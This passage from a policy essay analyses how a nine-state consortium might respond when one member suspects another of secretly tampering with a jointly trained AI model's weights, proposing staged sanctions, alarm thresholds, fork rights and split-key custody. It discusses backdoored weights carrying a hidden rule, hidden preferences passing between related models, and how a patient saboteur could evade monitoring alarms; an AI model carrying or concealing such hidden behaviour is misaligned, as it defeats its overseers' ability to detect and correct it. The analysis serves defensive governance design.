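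Leniency was not profitable in every version of the game. When the benefit of cooperating was only one and a half times the cost, players who always refused to cooperate earned the most. Patience with G makes sense for the nine states only while the joint model is worth much more to them than what they could achieve separately.

### Punishing innocent people by mistake

Players in that game could punish a partner only by refusing to cooperate. Experiments that let players impose fines have produced results less favourable to mild penalties.

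Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, put 192 people into groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, players received 20 units of money and could put any amount into a common fund, which paid every group member 0.4 units for each unit contributed. The group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each player earned the most by contributing nothing. In most groups, players could then fine one another, and each unit spent on a fine cost its target three units. Some groups saw everyone's true contributions, while others saw figures that each had a 90% or 50% chance of being correct and were otherwise random.

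Players imposed a fine at 12.8% of opportunities when all the figures were correct and at 25.2% when half were wrong, although the average fine was slightly smaller in the second case. The researchers had expected doubt to make players more reluctant to fine. When the figures were least reliable, players earned an average of 31.2 units per round in groups that could impose fines and 35.3 in groups that could not. Fines also discouraged cooperative players, as those who had contributed at least the average cut their next contribution by about half a unit for every unit spent on fining them.

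Grechenig and colleagues conclude that a group should impose the full penalty if its information is good enough and no penalty if it isn't, because intermediate penalties are probably worse than either. This is a direct objection to restricting G by stages.

*Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) found a similar problem over 50 rounds. Its 339 participants played in groups of three and contributed either all or none of their 20 tokens. In half of the experimental conditions, each contribution had a 10% chance of being shown to everyone as a refusal. Refusals always appeared correctly, so errors could only make an innocent player look guilty. The table gives the averages per player per round for these groups.

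| Fines available | Contribution (tokens) | Earnings after fines (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 22.02 |
| Mild: each point spent cost the target 3 | 9.60 | 19.10 |
| Severe: each point spent cost the target 6, without a cap | 16.04 | 23.48 |

Mild fines gave the worst result because many players still held back their tokens and the others kept fining them until the end. Severe fines made most players contribute, but players occasionally fined a contributor heavily, so the groups gained little overall. In a test on group averages, mild fines did significantly worse than severe ones, but the difference between mild fines and none was not significant.

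This evidence does not justify threatening G with expulsion from the start, because a player who paid a severe fine stayed in the group and could contribute in the next round, whereas an expelled state takes its chips and data with it. Other evidence casts doubt on the value of severity. In Baumann and Friehe's laboratory game on punishment under uncertain evidence, reported in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, potential violators responded strongly to the probability of punishment but not to its size.

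A fine also leaves its target free to do the same thing again. A restriction on access can prevent tampering even if it deters nobody, and this is the best answer to the objection raised by Grechenig and colleagues. The consortium's mild measures should therefore be precautions worth taking even without a deterrent effect.

Joint supervision, in which engineers from another state work alongside G's, is the obvious example. On the earlier scale, where expelling a guilty member gains 1, suppose that supervision gains 0.6 if G is guilty and loses 0.05 if it is innocent. Supervision breaks even when the probability of guilt is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8%, so it is just worthwhile at G's 10%. Taking away G's right to change the data, code or weights might gain a further 0.2 if G is guilty and lose a further 0.1 if it is innocent. The members should add that restriction only if the probability of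 guilt is above 33%.

### Who should decide on a penalty

The players in those experiments decided individually whom to fine. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) compares this with two other procedures in groups of five. In one, the group fined a player only if at least three of the other four voted for it. In the other, the computer picked one player to decide the fines for the whole group. When each contribution had a 10% chance of appearing as a refusal, average earnings were 57.97 points under majority voting, 50.92 under individual fines and 45.93 when one player decided for everyone.

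All four voters saw the same public record, so voting could not correct it when it was false. The main advantage of voting was that it blocked retaliation, since players who wanted to hit back at somebody for an earlier fine almost never found a majority. Contributors also tended to contribute less after a fine imposed by one player, but not after one that the group had voted for.

For the consortium, this is a reason not to let D restrict G on its own authority. But a vote will not protect G if all the other members believe a misleading questionnaire. Somebody has to check the evidence separately, and the members should agree in advance what triggers each restriction, because people readily punish on poor information.

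### How many alarms before expulsion

Suppose that the consortium's monitoring links an innocent member to a suspicious change in 2% of months. Over a year, nine members have 108 member-months between them, so the consortium should expect about two false alarms even if everyone is honest. If it expelled a member at its first alarm, the chance of expelling at least one innocent member within a year would be

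1 − 0.98¹⁰⁸ ≈ 89%.

The members could instead wait until the same member has caused several alarms in one year. An innocent member has a 2.3% chance of at least two false alarms in twelve months and a 0.15% chance of at least three. For the nine members together, the risk is as follows:

| Alarms needed for expulsion | Chance of expelling an innocent member within a year |
|---|---|
| One | 89% |
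| Two | 19% |
| Three | 1.4% |

A risk of 1.4% a year still adds up to about 13% over ten years. The table also assumes that alarms are independent, which they often won't be. If G's translations contain an odd turn of phrase, the same test may flag them month after month. If a member's first false alarm raised its monthly false-alarm rate to 20% for the rest of the year, the chance that some innocent member reaches three alarms would be about 48%. The consortium should therefore count a second alarm only if it has a different cause from the first, and let a member correct a harmless cause before retesting that member.

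Even three independent alarms may be too few to justify expulsion. Say that a member has a 1% chance of being a saboteur, and that a saboteur would set off an alarm in 30% of months. An alarm is then 15 times as likely from a saboteur as from an innocent member. A quiet month is evidence of innocence, because it is about 1.4 times as likely from an innocent member. Three alarms and nine quiet months in a year raise the probability of guilt from 1% to

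0.01 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁹ / (0.01 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁹ + 0.99 × 0.02³ × 0.98⁹) ≈ 62%.

That is below the 75% threshold. A fourth alarm in place of a quiet month would raise the figure to 97%. With figures like these, three alarms would justify a serious restriction and a thorough inquiry, but expulsion would need more evidence.

The same calculation supports letting restrictions expire. If a member sets off an alarm in its first month, the probability of guilt rises from 1% to 13%. If eleven months without an alarm follow, it falls to 0.4%, because a saboteur would probably have set off more alarms by then. Months without an alarm are weaker evidence of innocence when the member is under close supervision, since a guilty member has reason to behave while others are watching. The consortium should therefore continue its ordinary monitoring after the restriction ends and give these later months more weight.

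The three-alarm rule also protects a saboteur. A member whose tampering set off an alarm in 30% of months would, on average, reach its first alarm after a little over three months and its third after ten. It would have a 25% chance of setting off fewer than three in any given year. A saboteur that tampered once, set off one alarm and then stopped would stay in the consortium indefinitely.

### A ladder of six stages

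The members can reduce this loss by responding to every credible alarm while reserving expulsion for much stronger evidence. The stages below are a worked proposal for nine states. The accused member has no vote on measures against itself, so the votes are out of eight. An alarm counts only if a member other than the accuser has reproduced the finding, and further alarms count only if they have different causes.

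| Stage | Trigger | Votes | Duration | Rights the member keeps | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint supervision of staff | One alarm | 3 | 90 days | All rights, but outside engineers work alongside its staff | Automatic |
| Loss of write access | Second alarm within 12 months, or refusal of supervision | 5 | 6 months | Use of the model, new checkpoints, logs and vote | Automatic, then 90 days of supervision |
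| Loss of new checkpoints | Third alarm within 12 months, or a replay that points to undeclared data in its segments | 5 | 6 months | Existing copies, use of the model as a hosted service, and vote | Automatic, then 90 days of supervision |
| Suspended vote | Panel finds it more likely than not that the member's staff tampered | 6 | Up to 12 months | Seat, right to speak, access to the evidence and the hosted service | Panel withdraws its finding, or the member completes agreed security changes |
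| Full suspension | Panel puts the chance that the government ordered or concealed the tampering above 60% | 6 | 12 months, renewable by a new vote | Existing copies and right of appeal, with no duty to pay | Five votes, or expiry, then supervision |
| Expulsion | Panel puts that chance above 75% after a full hearing | 7 | Permanent | Whatever the exit terms allow | New application after three years |

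Under the earlier plan for a rerun, engineers from two states already run each segment together. Joint supervision would extend this to the rest of G's work, such as preparing data and maintaining code. G could refuse to admit outsiders to a site to protect its secrets. It would then lose write access, but nobody should treat the refusal as proof of guilt.

Withholding new checkpoints is a separate stage because a saboteur can use them even after losing write access. It could examine them to see whether its change survived later training, or collect a more valuable set of weights before leaving. An innocent member loses less if the others let it use the current model as a hosted service, but it must then let the host see its questions or restrict what it asks.

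The measures on access mostly limit what G's engineers can do, while suspending G's vote and the stages after it take away the state's rights as a member. Those stages require more evidence, because an engineer may have acted for a rival power or out of personal anger, without the government's knowledge. If G uncovered such an engineer and handed over the evidence, the consortium should help it improve its security and leave its membership alone. The vote matters because members vote on security rules and restart points, and a guilty government could use its vote to keep a weakness open.

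D and G could each choose one of the panel's five investigators, and the other seven members could choose three, with none coming from D or G. The panel will not be able to tell 60% from 65%, so the figures in the table are categories of confidence rather than measurements. A panel that often condemned innocent members would also lose support. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016), players chose between different systems of punishment. Whether they preferred a central authority depended on how well they could observe one another's contributions and on whether cooperative players escaped punishment.

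The consortium should prepare for a member's return as carefully as for its suspension. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2024) studied groups in which enforcement had failed. Groups with a facilitator learned from the failure, while those without one kept their initial misconceptions and either abandoned enforcement or designed less sophisticated rules. When a restriction on G ends, an outside chair could therefore lead the members in reviewing what set off the alarm, whether the restriction helped and which test to change. The consortium should also publish a finding of innocence as widely as it published the restriction.

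Under the staged process, D's complaint leads to a modest result. If another member repeats the questionnaire and three members vote for the restriction, G's staff work under supervision for 90 days. D gets some protection for the rerun, and G keeps its vote and its access to the model.

### Three precedents

No institution appears to have used a staged process like this in a dispute over a jointly trained model. The closest precedents come from open-source software, a fighter-jet programme and European diplomacy, and in each the central facts were clearer than they are in the dispute between D and G.

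In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to test whether reviewers would notice. They used invented names but later described the experiment in a paper, so nobody disputed that it happened. In April 2021, a student from the same research group submitted further changes that reviewers considered useless. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, suspected another experiment, but the student denied it and said the changes came from a new software tool for finding errors.

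Kroah-Hartman responded by banning contributions from the entire university and proposing to remove 190 earlier ones. This was close to expulsion over a first, disputed suspicion, although the admitted experiment had made that suspicion much more plausible. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then organised a review of 435 changes from the university and reported in May that the vast majority were sound and 39 needed correction. Those 39 did not prove sabotage, because a change can be incorrect without being malicious. The board also proposed that the university could resume contributing if it had an experienced developer check contributions before submitting them.

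Linux could tolerate the ban because it could do without one university's contributions for a while. As with XZ Utils, reviewers could also correct each change separately, which is impossible with a set of weights. But the ban covered many people who had no connection with the experiment. If the board had reviewed the changes before the ban, it could have restricted the research group without excluding the university.

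Turkey's removal from the F-35 fighter programme was more gradual. Turkey was a partner that built parts for the aircraft and had ordered 100 of the jets, but it also bought the Russian S-400 air defence system. In April 2019, the United States stopped deliveries of F-35 equipment to Turkey. In June, it set a deadline of 31 July for Turkish personnel to leave their training in the United States. The first S-400 parts arrived in Turkey on 12 July, and five days later the White House announced that Turkey could not remain in the programme.

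Both governments agreed that Turkey had bought the system. They disagreed about whether operating it near the F-35 would help Russia learn how to detect the aircraft, and Turkey proposed a joint technical group to study the question. The United States attached a clear condition to each step it took, because Turkey could still cancel the purchase. If G did not tamper with the model, it has nothing it can stop doing to end the restrictions, so its return to full membership has to depend on time and inspections instead of a confession.

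The American steps also failed to change Turkey's decision, and removing Turkey was expensive. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts, and the Pentagon expected to spend at least $500 million moving the work elsewhere. A consortium that depends on G's chips or data should arrange substitutes before it needs them, or the threat of suspension will not be credible.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, acted much faster against Russia. It suspended Russia's rights of representation on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, but Russia was still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. Russia announced its withdrawal from the Council on 15 March, and the next day the Council ended its membership with immediate effect. Russia remained a party to the convention until 16 September, so people could still bring complaints about acts committed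 before that date.

Russia did not dispute that it had sent troops into Ukraine, only whether it was justified, so the Council did not need an investigation to establish the event. The case therefore supports skipping stages when a violation is grave and evident. If G's government admitted that it had ordered the tampering, the consortium would have no reason to begin with 90 days of supervision. The Council also suspended Russia's rights while keeping its duties in force, and the nine states should do the same if they want a suspended G to preserve its logs and answer the panel's questions.

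In an earlier dispute with Russia, suspension did not achieve its aim. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Council's parliamentary assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights. The delegation stopped attending, and in 2017 Russia stopped paying its contribution to the Council's budget, which became a problem for the organisation. In 2019, the assembly restored the delegation's rights although Russia still held Crimea. Partial suspension can thus put pressure on the members that impose it as well as on the member they suspend.

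### What a saboteur can do while the ladder runs

The most obvious objection to the ladder is that it gives a saboteur time. The saboteur in the earlier example has almost seven months on average between its first and third alarms, or about 3.3 months in each stage. If joint supervision blocks half its attempts and the loss of write access blocks 90%, it can do as much damage in that time as in two months of free access. This estimate assumes that blocked attempts still set off alarms. If supervision makes the saboteur more careful instead, it will do less damage each month but stay longer.

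Measures applied to the model can reduce the remaining risk. Any member can already lock a suspect checkpoint for 14 days on its own, so the members do not need an emergency power to expel G. They could also briefly bar every state from changing the affected data or code. This would stop G's engineers as effectively as suspending G, and would be easier to defend if the culprit were not from G.

A patient saboteur could still wait for the restrictions to expire. The consortium can discourage this by keeping a record of old alarms and letting the panel reconsider them when it finds new evidence, such as a detection method that works on M2. However, old alarms should not count towards the automatic triggers, because accumulated false alarms would eventually move every innocent member through the stages of sanctions.

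D could also exploit the rules by raising alarms about G until one of its allies repeated three of them. Requiring D to describe its tests beforehand would again limit the problem, as would drawing lots to choose the member that repeats them. The panel should be able to dismiss a series of alarms that all come from the same accuser, and a member that fabricates evidence should face the same staged sanctions.

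### Members too powerful to suspend

A ladder may work against small members and fail against large ones. If G supplied half the consortium's chips, the harm from expelling it wrongly might be twelve times the benefit of expelling it rightly, rather than three times, and the threshold for expulsion would rise from 75% to 92%. The formula would then treat G more favourably than smaller members because of its size, though the others might accept this as a practical necessity.

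Voting rules can have the same effect. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would hold more than half the votes, so the other states could never pass a measure against it if it could vote on that measure. Barring it from the vote would solve the legal problem, but the others would still need its chips. A partner in the F-35 programme that wanted to remove the United States would have faced the same difficulty.

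The lower stages are the consortium's best protection against a powerful member, because joint supervision costs about the same for a large state as for a small one. The members could make supervision automatic after an alarm, so that no state would have to vote openly against its main supplier. They could also apply it permanently to everyone who can change the training data or code. This would be more expensive and expose more secrets, but no member could complain of being singled out.

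*Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* has been tried as another answer to poor information about individuals.

In that 2023 experiment, players saw only unreliable signals about one another but knew the group's total output exactly. They could commit in advance to a penalty on everyone if cooperation fell short of a target. The nine states could not copy this directly because they have no exact measure of tampering, but they could agree to pause training for all members after an unexplained alarm. A powerful member would then lose as much time as the others, and more computing power, because more of its chips would be idle.

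## Writing a right to fork the shared weights

If the other members refuse both to restrict G and to pay for a rerun, D can keep using a model it distrusts, or leave and develop its own. If it left, it would have to start from scratch unless the founding agreement gave members a right to fork a shared checkpoint. MacAskill, Belfield and the AI Alliance each describe who would hold the weights of a joint model, but they don't specify the terms for leaving, so the clause drafted below is a worked proposal.

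### What a fork needs besides weights

The weights are the easiest part to hand over. In the earlier example, the weights and the optimizer's state total 12 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. With the weights and a modest number of chips, D could run the model and fine-tune it for its legal work.

Continuing the main training takes much more. Engineers need the optimizer's state, which includes a running average of recent corrections. Without it, they have to restart cautiously and lose some progress. They need the code and settings, because a badly chosen learning rate can undo what the model has learned. They need data for the remaining segments and the log of the earlier ones, because without the log D could not check which data its copy had already been trained on. They also need colleagues who have managed a large run. If engineers from two states ran each segment together,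 as in the plan for the rerun, every member would have a few engineers with that experience.

Data may be the hardest of these to obtain. A partner that left Tapestry would take the shared weights and its own data, but not the sensitive data that other partners keep at their sites. Anthony Annunziata, the AI Alliance's chairman, similarly points out in the coalition's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* that even models with published weights typically come without their training data or pipelines.

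D would also have to find the computing power. The rerun from checkpoint 768 takes the whole consortium six weeks, but it would take D about a year with a ninth of the chips. Belfield suggests that chipmakers could sell their newest chips first, or even exclusively, to the joint project, which could pass them on after training a model with them. A state that left such a project might have to use older hardware.

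A group of departing states would do better. Belfield thinks American allies might credibly threaten to start a project without the United States, using chip technology from the Netherlands and East Asia, researchers from Britain and Canada, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He still calls this "very much a second-best alternative".

### Which checkpoint to take

D already has M2, because each of the nine states runs a copy for its own services. D could leave with that copy and pay nothing for training, but it would keep the fault it complained about. The table compares D's options if it alone pays for retraining. It assumes, as before, that the chance of tampering is 20%, that 80% of the suspicion falls on the last quarter of the run, and that D would bear half of the $10 billion loss. It also assumes that D's own training is clean and that suspicion is spread evenly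 within the last quarter.

| Fork from | Training D pays for | Chance that the fork is altered | Expected total for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,024 (M2) | None | 20% | $1.00 billion |
| Checkpoint 832 (M1) | $0.21 billion | 8% | $0.61 billion |
| Checkpoint 768 | $0.28 billion | 4% | $0.48 billion |
| Checkpoint 256 | $0.83 billion | 1.3% | $0.89 billion |
| The beginning | $1.10 billion | 0% | $1.10 billion |

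Checkpoint 768 is the best choice for D, but probably not for anyone else. If the other eight members share the remaining $5 billion of loss equally, the expected cost of M2 to each of them is $125 million, less than half of what any one of them would pay to retrain from checkpoint 768 alone.

A fork copies every weight, including any that carry a hidden rule, so if the consortium splits and both sides keep M2, any tampering with M2 affects both. Two teams that trained separate models, each with an independent 20% risk of tampering, would have a 96% chance of at least one clean model between them. With two forks of M2 the chance is 80%, the same as with one. The two sides also could not use their forks to check each other, because two tampered forks would give the same slanted answer about the sea boundary and the agreement would look like confirmation. Later training might weaken the rule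 in one fork and not in the other, but nobody could rely on that.

Even after leaving with checkpoint 768, D should not train its fork on text that M2 or its descendants generated. The fork would share a recent ancestor with the consortium's later models, and in the experiments on subliminal learning, hidden preferences passed most readily between closely related models.

A fork removes the need to agree on a single restart point. Member I could restart from checkpoint 256 and pay for the extra training, while the others continued from checkpoint 768.

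G might want to leave with M2, since it denies that anything is wrong with the model. While the quarantine lasts, the other members have good reason to refuse, because G could put M2 back into use or build new models on it. Once the ban on use expires, they have little reason to treat G's request differently from any other member's.

### Three ways of holding the weights

Whether D can use its right to fork depends on who holds the checkpoint it wants. D runs M2 on its own servers, but checkpoint 768 is in an archive that other members may control.

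Belfield considers two ways to give participating states access to a finished model. Users could send their questions to the project's servers, or the project could transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each state. That body could then fine-tune the model and offer it to users there. He compares the second arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. The licensed bodies would be monitored to prevent copying and dangerous fine-tuning. Belfield writes that allies could always withdraw from the project, although he expects the US government to make the decisions. A state that withdrew would presumably lose its licence, but the weights would still be on its territory, and the project would have to trust it to delete them.

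Tapestry is far more permissive. The AI Alliance promises partners a "right to sovereign derivatives", which lets each partner align its own version with its own values without changing the shared base. The project's technical website also lists the right to exit among the things countries need from AI infrastructure. Each site trains on its own copy of the weights, so a partner that leaves can use them without anyone else's key. For the same reason, the other partners cannot keep the weights from a saboteur or enforce a quarantine. This matters less to Tapestry than it would to the nine states, because the AI Alliance intends the base model to be open source. The working groups meant to turn Tapestry's principles into rules for participants are still provisional.

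MacAskill proposes the tightest control. His nine founding members would each hold part of the weights, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. A footnote in Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing for this.

### How a split key works

Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose that three members want to share the secret number 5 so that any two of them can recover it. A dealer picks a line that meets the vertical axis at 5, such as

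y = 5 + 3x,

and gives each member one point on it. The first member gets (1, 8), the second (2, 11) and the third (3, 14). When the first two compare their points, they see that the line rises by 3 with each step to the right. One step to the left of 8 takes them to 5. The first member alone knows only that the line passes through (1, 8), and lines through that point can meet the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous whole numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that a single share gives away nothing at all.

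To require three members, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. To require six, the dealer uses

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

where *s* is the secret and the other five coefficients are random. Six points determine the curve, while five leave every value of *s* equally possible.

In practice, the members would split the key to the encrypted file instead of the file itself, because each share is as long as the secret and a key has only a few dozen characters. Each founder should also store its own copy of the encrypted file. If the file existed only in American data centres, six founders could assemble the key and still have no file to decrypt.

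Under MacAskill's plan, any six of the nine founders can decrypt the weights, and any four can prevent it by withholding their shares. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 do not include the United States. If a dispute divides the founders five to four, neither side can decrypt the weights.

Under the voting rules, releasing the weights needs two thirds of the votes, so the United States can veto any release with its 52%. The other eight founders have 15% between them, but six of them could assemble the key and decrypt the weights in defiance of the vote.

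A member can also win a vote to release the weights and still be unable to decrypt them. MacAskill's summary requires the founders' consent for a major decision, but his draft treaty omits this requirement. Companies may buy shares in the project, but without votes. If they bought all of the 23% on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes. Under the draft treaty it could then approve a release by itself, but it would still need five other founders to decrypt anything. If the nine states used the same split key, D could win a vote on its fork and still not get a copy, because G would need only three allies to withhold the key.

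Neither MacAskill's draft treaty nor its footnotes include terms for suspending a member or letting one withdraw. The project would own every model, so a state that left would have no claim to a copy. It would also have trouble developing a fork, because members and non-members alike need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, and countries that train without it lose access to AI-related trade. One footnote mentions a variant in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. A departing state might then keep some chips if they were on its own territory.

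Splitting the key works best for checkpoints that nobody uses from day to day, such as a quarantined M2 or an archived checkpoint 768. A data centre has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, and whoever operates the machines could then copy them. Any computer that has assembled the key could also keep a copy of it.

### What separation does to a model

Tapestry's first runs suggest that partners get a worse model when they train apart for longer. The AI Alliance reports that halving the number of times the sites merged their weights, with total training held constant, made the result about a third worse. A site that lost its connection to a peer kept training on the last update it had received. D could likewise continue alone, but it would miss any improvements the other eight made afterwards.

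These figures do not show how much worse a fork would be. Models drift apart when they merge rarely, and averaging two that have drifted far apart can damage both. A fork that never merges again avoids that damage but loses whatever later merges would have added. The results come from only two small proofs of concept. The next runs, planned for September to November 2026, are to include more sites and test how often sites with unequal hardware should merge.

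The result suggests that a fork would be hard to reverse. If D and the consortium settled their dispute after two years, they probably could not average their models and continue from there. They would have to choose one model as the new shared base, and the other side would lose most of its separate work.

### The Ethereum split of 2016

The Ethereum community combined a rollback with a fork in a well-known dispute over money. Ethereum is a public ledger that records who owns a digital currency called ether, and The DAO was an investment fund run by a computer program on that ledger. According to Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws*, the fund raised about 12 million ether, worth roughly $150 million, between 30 April and 28 May 2016. On 17 June, somebody began exploiting a flaw in the program and diverted 3.6 million ether, about a third of the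 total.

The fund had its own exit procedure, called a split. The US securities regulator described it as complicated and said it took about 46 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Confirms Certain ICOs Are Securities Offerings; Regulators Renew Focus on Cryptocurrencies*. An investor who started a split on the day the sale closed could not have completed it before the attack, which came 20 days later.

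Ethereum's developers first proposed a mild response, a soft fork, which is a rule change that older software can still accept. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, put the proposal to the miners, who run the computers that add entries to the ledger. ForkLog's *Ethereum Soft Fork Voting Commences* (2016) reports that miners had agreed to it in advance so that the community could keep discussing alternatives to a hard fork, a rule change that older software rejects. Like a quarantine, the soft fork was meant to gain time.

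The community chose a hard fork. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the software, did not want to decide and left the choice to users. Wilcke (2016) wrote on its behalf in *To fork or not to fork* that "no decision is the right one". In an online vote, 87% of participating ether holders were in favour, according to Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*. On 20 July, the new software moved about 12 million ether, including the diverted part, into an account from which investors could reclaim their money. Buterin (2016) reported that day in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners had switched to the new version.

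Some users rejected the hard fork and continued the old ledger under the name Ethereum Classic. Their declaration of independence defended a record that nobody could alter. Critics of the fork also complained that some of its influential supporters had money in The DAO and stood to benefit (Fortune, 2016). By that September the old ledger's currency had a market value of $119 million, and the thief still controlled about 5% of it. The foundation put its resources into the new ledger, but Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that it had never opposed other uses of its code. Both ledgers still operate ten years later, and ether is the second most valuable cryptocurrency after bitcoin.

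The fork let each side act on its own view of whether to reverse the transfer. Those who kept the old ledger also kept the thief's holdings, which shows what forking from the disputed state involves. But Ethereum had several advantages over the nine states. Everyone could see which ether had moved, so users argued about whether to reverse the transfer, not whether it had happened. The developers could undo that one transfer without changing other people's transactions. The ledger was public, so the minority could copy it without a key or permission, whereas D needs both, as well as $275 million.

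### A draft clause

The nine states could adopt the following text when they set up the consortium. It works with the locks, the panel and the stages of restriction described earlier.

1. Any member may leave with a copy of a shared checkpoint, alone or together with others. A panel finding that its staff more likely than not tampered with the model suspends this right until the panel withdraws the finding or the resulting suspension ends. An expelled member loses the right.
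2. A member may use the right after a dispute has passed through a full 90-day lock and the others have either rejected its request for a rerun or completed a rerun without settling the dispute.
3. The member may take the accepted checkpoint or any earlier one, but not a checkpoint under quarantine or a descendant of one. A member that has lost access to new checkpoints may take only those from before that restriction.
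4. The copy comes with the optimizer's state, the training code, the log and all data whose contributors consent to the transfer.
5. The member gives 90 days' notice, in which it names the checkpoint and the site that will hold it. An outside inspector must approve the site's security before the transfer.
6. If the panel is investigating the member when it gives notice, the transfer waits for the panel's finding, but for no more than a further 90 days.
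7. When the inspector confirms that the member has met these conditions, the custodian releases the key to that checkpoint and to no other.

The first paragraph lets a member keep the right to fork while it is under joint supervision or without write access. If a single alarm could remove this right, D could trap G in the consortium by raising one. The sixth paragraph addresses the opposite danger, a saboteur that expects a panel investigation and tries to leave with the weights before the panel reports.

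At least six months pass between the complaint and the transfer, compared with 46 days for a split from The DAO. During that time, D can use an older model and the others can reconsider a rerun. A much longer wait would make the right worthless, because the checkpoint would be out of date by the time D received it.

The last paragraph requires the key to be divided differently. If six of nine shares are needed, G and three allies can block the clause by withholding theirs, regardless of what they signed. The consortium could instead issue 14 shares, one to each state and five to an outside custodian, and still require six. The custodian could then open a checkpoint with the departing member but not alone, and six states could still open it without the custodian. Each checkpoint should have its own key, so that opening checkpoint 768 for D does not expose M2 or any later model.

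This arrangement makes theft easier because a thief would have to break into only two places, the custodian and one state, instead of six. To compensate, the custodian could split its five shares again among five institutions in different countries and require four of them to cooperate before it can use any of the shares.

### Another copy to steal and another developer to race

MacAskill wants an international project to have at least a short monopoly on developing AGI. A monopoly would let the project slow down at dangerous moments and make the weights easier to guard. A fork works against both aims, and the danger grows with the joint model's lead over other models.

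The added risk of theft depends heavily on how secure the fork's site is. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance per year of stealing the weights from the consortium. A fork at an equally secure site raises the combined risk to about 4%, while a fork at a site with a 10% risk raises it to almost 12%. If each theft causes a $10 billion loss, the secure fork adds about $0.2 billion a year in expected losses and the insecure one nearly $1 billion. The draft clause therefore makes the transfer depend on an inspection. Inspections are not enough if many members leave, because eight forks, each as secure as the original, would bring the combined risk to about 17%.

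For the nine states, the increase would be smaller than these figures, because each state already runs a copy of the model. D's departure would mainly remove one of those copies from joint oversight. A checkpoint also loses value with age, and openly released models may be nearly as capable as D's by the time D leaves. A thief who stole D's checkpoint might then gain little over a free download, except for whatever could be learned from the weights about the members' private data.

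An AGI project's old checkpoints, however, could still be ahead of any public model if its training runs were three or even ten times larger than would otherwise happen, as MacAskill suggests. The draft clause may therefore suit a model that writes memos and translates weather bulletins, but it would be reckless for a project whose models could help build weapons or automate AI research.

The worry about racing applies more to groups than to single states. A leading training run is projected to cost $2.8 billion in 2027. Nine members would pay about $310 million each, but D would have to pay the full amount. Its fork would soon fall behind and would serve mainly for D's own use. Five departing members could fund a run for $560 million each, leaving the other four to pay $700 million each for a competing one. The consortium could allow single members to fork under the clause but require a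 new negotiation when three or more want to leave together.

D may not need to possess the weights, because a neutral custodian could run D's fork on its own machines, separately from the consortium's model, and let D's engineers fine-tune it and inspect the logs. This resembles the central access that Belfield considers, except that D would decide how its version develops. The consortium would not have to hand over another copy, and D would not have to build a secure data centre. But the custodian could see D's legal drafts unless the hardware concealed them, and it could shut the fork down under political pressure. For D's model, the consortium could offer a hosted fork during the notice period and let D insist on a physical copy if D finds no host it trusts. For an AGI project, a hosted fork is probably the most that the other members could safely grant.

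## Whether easy exit steadies cooperation or invites defection

The draft clause would help D once its dispute has failed, but it would also change how all nine states behave before any dispute begins. A state that can leave with a usable model risks less by joining and loses less if the others catch it cheating. Both effects depend on the exit value, what a member can expect for itself after leaving, including the worth of its fork.

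### Complaints, threats and free copies

A member that dislikes how the others run an organisation can either leave or stay and complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice. A majority has more reason to listen to a complaint from a member that could leave.

If the nine states split the cost of the projected 2027 training run equally, D's share is $311 million, which the other eight would have to cover if D left. Rerunning the last quarter of the current model's training would cost $275 million, so the others would do better to pay for the whole rerun than to lose D. Without a right to fork, D's threat to leave would be weak, and the others might ignore its complaint.

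A fork also lets the parties end a dispute they haven't resolved. D can build on checkpoint 768 while the others carry on with M2. If D has to stay, it can use its vote and its 14-day locks to obstruct work on a model it distrusts.

Members may also contribute less when they cannot leave. *Entry or Exit?* (Nosenzo and Tufano, 2015) cites Justin Lin's 1990 article on Chinese collective farms, which linked the farm crisis of 1959 to 1961 to the peasants' loss of the right to withdraw. Much else changed in Chinese farming in those years, so the case cannot isolate the effect of exit.

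However, D's threat to leave is just as strong when its complaint is insincere. D could use it to demand a smaller contribution or more influence over the training data, and the others would save money by giving in to any demand that costs them less than $311 million.

A departing member also takes what others paid for. The training up to checkpoint 768 cost $825 million, of which D paid $92 million. The other eight still have the weights after D copies them, but they shared the cost expecting D to help pay for the next run.

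Hirschman warned that people who can leave easily may never learn to complain effectively. A state that expects to leave soon has little reason to spend months replaying G's segments or to lend the consortium its best engineers.

### How patience depends on the exit value

A standard calculation from game theory shows how the exit value affects the temptation to cheat. Let *c* be what a member earns in each period while everyone cooperates. If it cheats, it earns *t* once, the others find out and break off, and it earns *v* in every later period. Let δ be the member's patience, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies a benefit for each period it has to wait. Permanent cooperation is then worth

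*c* + δ*c* + δ²*c* + … = *c* / (1 − δ),

and cheating is worth

*t* + δ*v* / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as cheating if *c* ≥ (1 − δ)*t* + δ*v*, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (*t* − *c*) / (*t* − *v*).

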